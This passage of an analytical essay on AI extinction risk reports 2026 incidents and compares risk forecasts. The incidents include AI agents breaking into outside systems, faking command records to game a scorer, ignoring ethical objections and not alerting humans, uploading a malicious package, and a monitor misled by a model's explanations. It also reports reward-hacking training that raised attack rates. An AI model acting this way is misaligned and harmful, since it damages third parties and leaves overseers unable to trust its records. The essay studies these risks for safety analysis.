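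Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another asked the group for permission to email a researcher through a hijacked account, then dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulation. But in about 1,300 records, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

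The incident is also the best evidence so far on whether copies of an AI would work together, as Karnofsky assumed. One agent organised the work of hundreds of others, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test in order to gain information for the group. One agent tried to back out of such a sacrifice, but seems to have gone ahead after another urged it to keep its promise.

However, these agents had good reasons to cooperate, because they had similar tasks and were trying to fool the same scoring program. Most of the activity also came from a single model, a research prototype that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as not intended for release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written by one of the investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6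 Sol. Systems from rival companies, with different aims, might not help one another so readily.

The agents were also not very good at running a large organisation. They duplicated work, quarrelled and made confident predictions that were false. The attack weakened when most of its leading agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. A group trying to take over the world would have to survive much more determined interference than that.

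In at least 7% of the records, an agent faked results by appearing to run one command when it had really run another. The examples that investigators noticed were small tests, and the agents developed the technique to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but the technique might also fool a person who relies on the same records.

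The investigation took six days, covered a period that OpenAI chose, and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. It did not examine whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is the question most relevant to extinction risk.

### Claude models on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The incidents happened during tests much like OpenAI's. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and left the models online.

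Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded information about the company's users and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

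The fourth model, an internal research system, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. But when Anthropic replayed the same moment repeatedly, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts.

The company found that Mythos 5 had pursued its task recklessly and that its biased reasoning had explained away inconvenient evidence. The model kept writing that the internet around it was a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not. When the researchers edited the record to make those signs clearer, the model became more likely to acknowledge that people might suffer real harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unmistakable.

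Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide what they had done. Anthropic has an interest in reaching such conclusions about its own products, but it also withdrew an earlier, more favourable account that the models had simply mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It has given METR access to investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In that case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

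The researchers built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran it 150 times to see whether newer models would do the same. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

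In all of the harmful runs, the models wrote that something about the situation was fake. This is the opposite of the 2025 blackmail test, where Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it concluded that it was in a test. One possible explanation is that models behave well when they think their character is being tested, but excuse harmful behavior when they think the victims are simulated. If so, an AI might do terrible damage without wanting anyone to die, because it had wrongly convinced itself that no real people were involved.

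Biased reasoning can mislead other systems too. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's explanations led it to classify the activity as harmless. When the researchers gave it only the actions, it flagged about half. Anthropic says its newer blocking monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but the company learned about the weakness only after the incident.

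### From cheating to takeover

These incidents fit the usual explanation of misalignment, in which a system learns to pursue a good score in ways nobody intended. Anthropic tested this by recreating the Hugging Face attack in a simplified simulation. None of eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tests did in 38% of runs. Developers might prevent similar attacks by removing such flaws from training, although the flaws become harder to find as models become more capable.

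How much the incidents should change anyone's view of AI takeover depends on how surprising they would be if takeover were not a danger. Suppose that somebody gives a 10% chance that a much stronger AI would try to seize control. They think incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening if that is true and a 60% chance if it is false. They should now raise their 10% to about 14%:

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

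If they had thought the incidents only 10% likely in a world without that danger, they should raise it to 50%.

Readers who blame the impossible tasks and the faulty network settings will be closer to the first case, since both could cause trouble even with a fairly harmless system. Those who had expected safety training to keep models within their task should be closer to the second. There is evidence for both. Agents ignored their own ethical objections and pooled their efforts, which makes takeover easier to imagine, but they did not pursue any larger goal once they had access to a company's servers.

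The calculation also goes only as far as an attempt to seize control. Extinction would require the attempt to succeed and the system to then have a reason to kill everyone. The behavior of an agent pursuing a better test score is weak evidence about either.

### What has changed since the Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, they say, an AI must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. They found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the necessary level. They also report that experts disagree about whether an outcome as extreme as extinction is plausible.

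Their evidence dates from before December 2025. The table sets some of it beside the events of 2026.

| Ability | Evidence before December 2025 | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone for a long time | Agents could reliably finish some half-hour programming tasks, but lost track of longer ones | Claude models spent between 10 and 34 hours on single test runs, and OpenAI's agents kept up their projects for days |
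| Escaping oversight | Models switched off simulated monitoring in laboratory tests | OpenAI's agents faked some records of their actions |
| Getting resources | Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers | Mythos 5 failed to buy a phone number but found another way to register an account |
| Surviving a shutdown | In one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code to a new server | Most leaders of the Hugging Face attack stopped when their runs ended |

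The first row has changed the most. The earlier figure of half an hour is how long a human programmer would need for a task, while the later figures are how long the AI worked, so they aren't directly comparable. Even so, an agent that pursues one objective for more than a day is no longer an example of AI losing track. Bengio and colleagues had expected progress because the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

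The overall judgement has held up better. People regained control in every one of these incidents without extreme difficulty or expense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated in August that AI lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, as did Scribner in September. Both cite Bengio and colleagues, so they are not separate assessments of the newer evidence.

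It may also be getting harder to tell when the judgement stops being true. Leading models now often recognise when they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result. A model capable of escaping control could therefore appear less capable or better behaved than it was. Good test results alone would not show whether a model was hiding something, so investigators would need other evidence, such as its internal workings.

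### People, machinery and robots

Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, text written by AI can change people's beliefs as effectively as text written by humans. In one experiment they describe, training a system on human feedback made it better at convincing people that its answers were right, but didn't make the answers more accurate. They found that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. Getting thousands of workers to help with a plan that would kill them is also much harder than changing someone's opinion.

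The 2026 incidents are weak evidence about whether AI could control physical systems, because the agents only broke into computers and took or deleted data. Attackers can damage machinery through a network. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site more than 15 years ago, but its human designers knew the equipment in detail. How much an AI could do would also depend on what people connected it to, since an agent with permission to operate a power grid would not have to break into it.

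Chatbots are much closer to imitating people than robots are to replacing them. Factories worldwide use more than four million industrial robots, mostly for repetitive work in spaces people have arranged for them. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has run factories where robots build other robots for up to a month without supervision. People still supply the parts, repair the machines and deal with anything unexpected. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but they also depend on people to clean and repair them.

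Some AI models can control robots, but Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose systems still had trouble reasoning about physical space and recovering from simple mistakes during long tasks. A maintenance robot would have to do both whenever a pump failed in an unexpected way. Better software could improve this quickly, as Cotra expects, but the robots would also need replacement parts, and the factories that made those parts would need their own robots.

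OpenAI's agents could organise hundreds of copies of themselves, but they ran on computers that people powered, cooled and repaired. No company has a chip factory that has run for a year, repairs included, without a human visit. Such a factory would be clearer evidence that AI systems could operate independently of people.

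## What forecasters and experts estimate for AI and for other threats

In 2022 a group of AI experts and a group of experienced forecasters each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert gave 3% and the median forecaster 0.38%. Members of both groups also estimated the risks from nuclear weapons and pandemics under the same definitions, so even someone who doubts the individual numbers can use them to compare the threats.

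### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 80 of the participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, existential risk in general or other relevant fields. The other 89 were superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier contests, mostly by predicting political and economic events up to two years ahead. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined a team, read other people's reasons and revised their answers. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

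The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so for questions about the years after 2030 they also asked participants to predict one another's answers, and rewarded those who came closest. Someone who does this well may understand the evidence well, but may just know the other participants. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Institute, points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

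The table gives each group's median forecast for two outcomes by 2100. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The nuclear figures are from a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the pathogen figures are from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Threat | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
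|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | Experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
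| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |

For each threat, the organisers counted only specialists in that field as experts. About 30 experts gave forecasts for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons. The pathogen forecasts come from a separate survey, because the organisers worried that a team discussion of how to kill everyone with a disease might produce dangerous ideas. Only seven biological experts answered its final round, so one or two different people could have changed the median a lot.

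### From catastrophe to extinction

Superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but five times as likely to cause extinction. The last column explains the reversal. It is a rough estimate of how many catastrophes of each kind would go on to kill nearly everyone, or 1 − *Q* in the notation used earlier. AI's relative risk of extinction is its relative risk of catastrophe multiplied by its relative ratio. For superforecasters, that is

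0.53 × 9.6 ≈ 5.1,

and for experts it is

1.5 × 3.6 ≈ 5.5.

The two groups therefore agree quite closely on how AI compares with nuclear weapons as an extinction threat, although their figures for AI differ by a factor of eight. They reach that comparison in different ways. Superforecasters rate AI as the greater extinction threat only because they believe an AI catastrophe would be much harder to survive than a nuclear one. If they had applied their nuclear ratio to AI, their forecast for extinction from AI would have been about 0.04%, roughly half their nuclear figure.

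The teams' written arguments may explain why they believed this. A nuclear war would probably spare the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands, but an AI might use an unknown weapon or change the environment everywhere. One team imagined an AI that reduced the oxygen in the air to stop metal from rusting.

Other participants thought even an AI would struggle to kill everyone. One team counted two million people living in the Sahara and about 10,000 in uncontacted tribes. The tribes alone have about twice the 5,000 people who would need to survive to avoid extinction under the tournament's definition. This may be one reason the AI ratio is well below 100%.

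However, a ratio of medians need not match any one person's conditional probability. Suppose there were just three experts. The first gives 4% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, the second gives 12% and 0.6%, and the third gives 40% and 4%. The medians are 12% and 3%, as in the table, and their ratio is 25%. But the experts' own ratios are 75%, 5% and 10%, so none of them gives a 25% chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction.

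The AI ratio also varies widely between groups. Among the fifth of participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, it was 8% for experts and 5% for superforecasters, though this group had only five experts and 16 superforecasters. Hadshar also lists Metaculus forecasts of a 3.99% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity and a 1.9% chance that it kills more than 95%, a ratio of almost 50%. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, participants estimated a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people and a 5% chance that it would kill everyone, which, taken literally, means that any AI disaster that large would leave no survivors.

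For nuclear weapons, the ratio ranged from 2% to 10% across the tournament's groups of experts and superforecasters. Participants therefore fairly clearly expected AI to be harder to survive than nuclear war, though it is unclear how much harder. The AI experts' 25% matches the share that a power law fitted to war deaths would give. This is probably a coincidence, since nuclear experts gave a much lower ratio for nuclear war, which is itself a kind of war.

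Engineered pathogens have the highest ratio in the experts' forecasts and one of the lowest in the superforecasters'. The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no biological attack would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular attacks, or may have been thinking of other routes to extinction, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

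### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The organisers' review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

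AI has since gone much further than Olympiad problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a mathematical institute had offered a million dollars each, as the mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

Across all the questions with known outcomes, including those on climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results do not establish that the experts were right about extinction too. Both groups had expected too much from hydrogen fuel and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual participants were also no more accurate than a simple assumption that nothing would change. Most importantly, the most accurate short-term forecasters did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than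 the others.

Faster progress in AI could still give superforecasters reason to raise their estimates. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast for AI, same participants | 0.225% | 2% |
| Assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

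The comparison is not exact, because the second question asked about extinction from any cause, not just AI. Still, it suggests that agreement on when the technology will arrive would not settle the dispute. The experts' estimate was nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, so most of the gap must come from other beliefs, such as whether the AI would try to kill people and whether it could.

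Four months of discussion barely changed participants' minds, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The researchers find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if participants were looking for evidence to support what they already thought. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The researchers think people may look harder for confirmation when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

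The format may also have made agreement harder. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by the time they came. Another wished for live conversations instead of comment threads. So the failure to agree is only weak evidence that the two sides could never persuade each other.

### Ord's table and the surveys of researchers

Many people who discuss extinction risk still quote Ord's 2020 estimates. His table gives the risk of existential catastrophe, not just extinction, over roughly the next hundred years. The last two columns show his figures divided by the tournament's extinction forecasts.

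| Threat | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe | Compared with superforecasters | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% (1 in 10) | 26 times as high | 3.3 times as high |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% (1 in 30) | 330 times as high | 3.3 times as high |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1.4 times as high | About a fifth as high |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 5.6 times as high | The same |
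| All causes | 17% (1 in 6) | 17 times as high | 2.8 times as high |

Ord used a broader definition and a slightly later end date, so his figures should be higher. But his figure for nuclear war is lower than the experts', so definitions cannot explain that disagreement. Ord thought AI was a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought it was five times as dangerous. Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between threats is therefore wrong for the most important pair.

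Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem with definitions. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A researcher who expected AI to take control and treat people well could answer 50% without expecting anyone to die. There is no way to calculate the chance of extinction, or a ratio like the tournament's, from these answers.

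The same survey can also sound reassuring or alarming depending on which result someone quotes. The mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the mean was 14.4% when the question set a limit of a hundred years. That is close to the mean without a limit, so either researchers expected most of the danger to come within a century or they paid little attention to the limit.

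In a newer survey, people attending a public event at Harvard University answered nearly the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. People who attend an event about the dangers of AI are probably more worried than most. The wording also differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The Harvard result is therefore more useful for showing how much the choice of respondents matters than for estimating the risk.

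### The warnings of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, referred to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Hubinger also described the current risk as low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). His estimate of more than 10% refers to more capable systems that companies may soon build.

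Two months later Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave three public lectures in Toronto. He began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he explained that AI systems would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. On the first night he said it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover or soon after it. He put the risk of a takeover in 2027 alone at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

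If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the chance of a takeover within three years would be 27%. Christiano's 2023 estimates implied that about half of takeovers would kill most people. Applying that share to his new 10% figure gives a 5% chance of a takeover in 2027 that kills most of humanity. He may have changed his mind about the share, and killing "most" of humanity could still leave billions of people alive.

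The table lists these figures alongside others that news reports often quote together. Several of the remarks are older, including Yoshua Bengio's from 2023.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Paul Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | 2027 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takeover, or extinction in some reports | Not stated |
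| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | Not stated |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", without a definition | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy | At least 99.9% | "Doom", without a definition | Not stated |

Takeover and extinction are easily confused, as Hinton's estimate shows. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports his figure as the chance that AI causes human extinction. But in an interview that Fortune quotes, Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance "that these things will take over". If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, Hinton's estimate implies a 2.5–5% chance that everyone dies.

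Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is much less worried. Scribner quotes him as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If he means a nuclear war that kills a large part of humanity, the superforecasters also considered this more likely than an AI catastrophe. They still considered AI the greater extinction threat, because they expected more people to survive a nuclear war. If LeCun means a nuclear war that kills everyone, he disagrees with both groups in the tournament.

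Klainerman goes further and calls predictions that artificial general intelligence will soon kill everyone "irresponsible". He accepts that AI has made extraordinary progress in mathematics but doubts that it can keep improving itself without people. He compares the task to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can make many of the parts but have not got them to sustain one another. Likewise, AI systems have improved some of their own code under human direction but have not taken over the whole process of invention.

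That is a reason to doubt the shortest timelines, but it is also a forecast, and Klainerman gives no probability for it. Someone who thought he had only a 20% chance of being wrong could still be seriously worried about extinction. Klainerman objects to predictions made with unwarranted certainty, but Hubinger's estimate leaves up to a 90% chance that AI will not kill everyone in the next ten years.

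The warnings may also reflect the interests of the people who make them. Critics told Axios that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger made his statement. But Coxon had just resigned, and several people who do not work at AI companies have given similar estimates. Anthropic's employees have also seen unreleased models, so they have evidence that outsiders lack and cannot check.

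### Why the figures are so far apart

Similar percentages can describe very different levels of danger if they cover different periods. Ord gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in about a century, and Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction in a decade. A 10% risk in every decade would add up to a 65% chance over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰), though the danger may not recur in that way.

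The date of the estimate matters too. Tournament participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median AI expert at that time gave a 1.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2050. Hubinger's figure is about ten times as high and covers a period less than half as long. Part of that difference may be a reasonable response to four years of rapid progress.

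Estimates also depend on who gives them. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. A commenter on the announcement reports that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Experts who thought the subject was silly might have been the first to leave, or might never have applied. Superforecasters, however, may expect too little dramatic change because they earned their reputation on questions where it is rare.

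People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. These dangers have little in common scientifically, so the pattern suggests that some people are readier than others to believe in disasters, whatever they know about AI.

Forecasters normally limit such differences by starting from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. This was difficult even for nuclear weapons. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far too small to meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, so most teams counted no cases. Some participants then used the rule of three, which says that if something has never happened in *n* years, its annual probability is very likely below 3/*n*. With *n* = 77, the limit is 3.9% a year. At that rate, a nuclear catastrophe would be about 95% likely by 2100, so the record rules out very little. Other participants counted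 near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, but then had to guess how close each one had come to war. One team's answer changed by a factor of ten or more depending on which base rate it used.

For superintelligence, there are no years of experience to put into the formula, so forecasters have to build an estimate from judgements about how soon people will develop the technology, what goals it will have and how much power it will have. If two people differ by a factor of three on each of those judgements, always in the same direction, their estimates differ by a factor of 27.

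### Whether the figures are only guesses

Hinton calls his own estimate a "wild guess", and many critics think that people should stop giving such numbers. One argument for this is that no one can check them. Suppose that humanity survives until 2100. Someone who gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction had expected survival with a probability of 99.62%, and someone who gave 3% had expected it with a probability of 97%. The evidence in favour of the first forecast would be

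99.62 / 97 ≈ 1.03,

which is next to nothing. If humanity died out, there would be nobody left to compare them.

Forecasting contests work best when people quickly find out how accurate they were. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that predictions about extinction don't provide this feedback, and that there are no obvious short-term events to predict instead. Two of the three later helped run the tournament.

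Small changes in a question can also greatly change the answer. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. One of the Institute's staff expected a weaker effect among experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities, but the organisers had not tested this. If estimates fell by a factor of only a thousand, 3% would still become 0.003%.

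The usual reply is that people have to act on some estimate whether or not they write it down. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI takeover is treating the risk as very low, which is also a guess. Stating a number at least lets others ask which outcome it refers to, over what period, and why it isn't ten times higher or lower. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a similar argument and adds that estimates from the people who built the technology deserve serious attention.

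This is a good reason to keep making estimates, though it doesn't make any of them accurate. A researcher who says 10% may only mean that the technology is unprecedented and that disaster is neither certain nor negligible. Axios contrasts such talk with how most people would react if an aircraft maker's head of safety gave the next generation of planes a one in ten chance of catastrophe. That estimate would be more reliable than Hubinger's, because it would rest on tests and the record of earlier aircraft, and Hubinger has nothing comparable for superintelligence. But most passengers would also refuse to board if the head of safety said that nobody knew how to work out the risk.

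Comparisons between threats may be more reliable than the individual figures, because some errors affect all of a person's estimates in the same way. A simple average of the tournament's expert and superforecaster estimates puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1.7% from AI and 0.31% from nuclear weapons. A geometric average, which gives less weight to the higher figure, produces 1.1% and 0.2%. By either average, AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction.

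## Whether AI belongs beside nuclear war and pandemics as a priority

A government could accept that AI is five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction and still put more effort into preventing nuclear war. Nuclear war could kill billions without killing everyone, and governments have decades of experience controlling the weapons. Critics have other reasons for not acting on the comparison, and people who accept it disagree about what governments should do.

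### A danger that nobody has seen

Nuclear weapons and diseases have already killed large numbers of people, while an AI takeover is conjecture. RAND's Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom".

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that many warnings about AI are really about something else. The argument starts from the formula

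risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hazard is the chance of a harmful event, exposure is what people could lose, and vulnerability is the share of that which the event would destroy. If somebody uses AI to design a virus, the direct hazard comes from the virus, and if an AI launches nuclear missiles, it comes from the missiles. Benthall therefore finds it odd that these scenarios cause alarm about AI rather than about the neglect of epidemiology and nuclear disarmament. If such a virus is possible, someone may eventually make it without AI.

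Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone releases an engineered virus, and that it would kill 1% of the world's 8.3 billion people. The expected loss is 8.3 million lives. Vaccines that halved the death toll would reduce the expected loss as much as AI safeguards that halved the chance of a release, and the vaccine research might also help against natural diseases.

That is a good case for spending on public health, but AI still affects the hazard. If it let someone make the virus ten years sooner, society would have ten years less to prepare, and if it let thousands more people try, a release would be more likely. The argument is even weaker against a misaligned AI that can adapt, because if it found people well protected against viruses, it could look for another method. Benthall treats domination by AI as a separate danger and wants researchers to study how far AI depends on energy,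 components and money, and how easily people could sabotage its supplies. Cotra and Lee's disagreement about human labour is part of that question.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier inventions that spread gradually while people stayed in control. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and later measurements showed which. They say nuclear war is different because no measurement made today could show whether it will happen.

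The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that speculative risks should get lower priority as a class. The asteroid is a better example for that side of the argument, since astronomers responded to a 2% chance of impact by observing it more closely. The distinction between speculative and other risks also works less well for extinction than for war. Nuclear war is certainly possible, but the dispute over soot and survival leaves open whether it could kill everyone, so extinction by nuclear war is speculative in the same sense as extinction by AI.

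Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a dangerous system would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. For example, nobody would give more responsibility to a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly. The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using access nobody had given them. However, people stopped the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on defences outside the AI, such as better computer security.

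Some critics want to see a first case before they act, which is impossible with extinction. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) contrasts familiar risks, for which pilots and surgeons have checklists, with new ones that leave no room for trial and error. One of the main disputes about AI is whether it allows any trial and error. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments from an interview podcast into their premises. They found that Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, near opposite ends of the debate, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do. But LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures to each new danger, as they have before, while Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance.

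Researchers cannot wait for extinction to confirm the danger, but they should still look for earlier evidence, such as AI systems that hide their abilities, resist shutdown or run factories without people. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, recommends asking what evidence would support or challenge a supposed danger and whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time. Governments could wait for the first serious warnings before acting if AI would need several more years to become able to take over, but not if it would need only a few weeks.

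### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to use secret powers to prevent human extinction. The listener thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that this is true. By Bostrom's smallest estimate humanity's future contains 10¹⁶ lives, so the gift would save an expected

10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ = 10,000 lives.

By this reasoning, the listener should give the money to the stranger rather than to a charity that would certainly save 9,000 people with it. If the listener becomes more sceptical, the stranger only has to promise to save more lives. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and some critics think the case for worrying about AI has the same fault.

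The problem is much less serious if the probability is several per cent, because the argument then no longer depends on counting future people. A 3% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive today means 249 million expected deaths, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% means 32 million. A one in a trillion chance means less than a hundredth of a death. Price similarly replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

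Even so, a large risk does not justify every measure against it. Halving a 3% risk would save about 125 million expected lives, but a project that reduced it by a trillionth would save almost none unless one again counted future generations. Advocates of a project need to say how large the risk is and how much the project would reduce it. They also need to show that the project would not increase the risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor fear some restrictions on AI would do.

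Like other critics, the two researchers also regard figures such as 3% as guesses, because forecasters of AI disaster have neither a good set of past cases nor a precise model. If they are right, a critic can reject the reply to the Pascal's mugging objection by rejecting the 3% figure.

Price gives the usual reply that people have to act on some estimate. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost shuttles on two of 135 missions, so the engineers were much closer. But those engineers knew the shuttle in detail, so the example is a better reason to listen to worried AI specialists than to trust their exact figures.

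Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very rough guide to how low a risk must be before people can ignore it. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk are 38,000 times that rate for AI, 7,400 times for nuclear weapons and 180 times for natural pathogens. By this standard, all three threats are too large to ignore, but it doesn't determine which should be the top priority.

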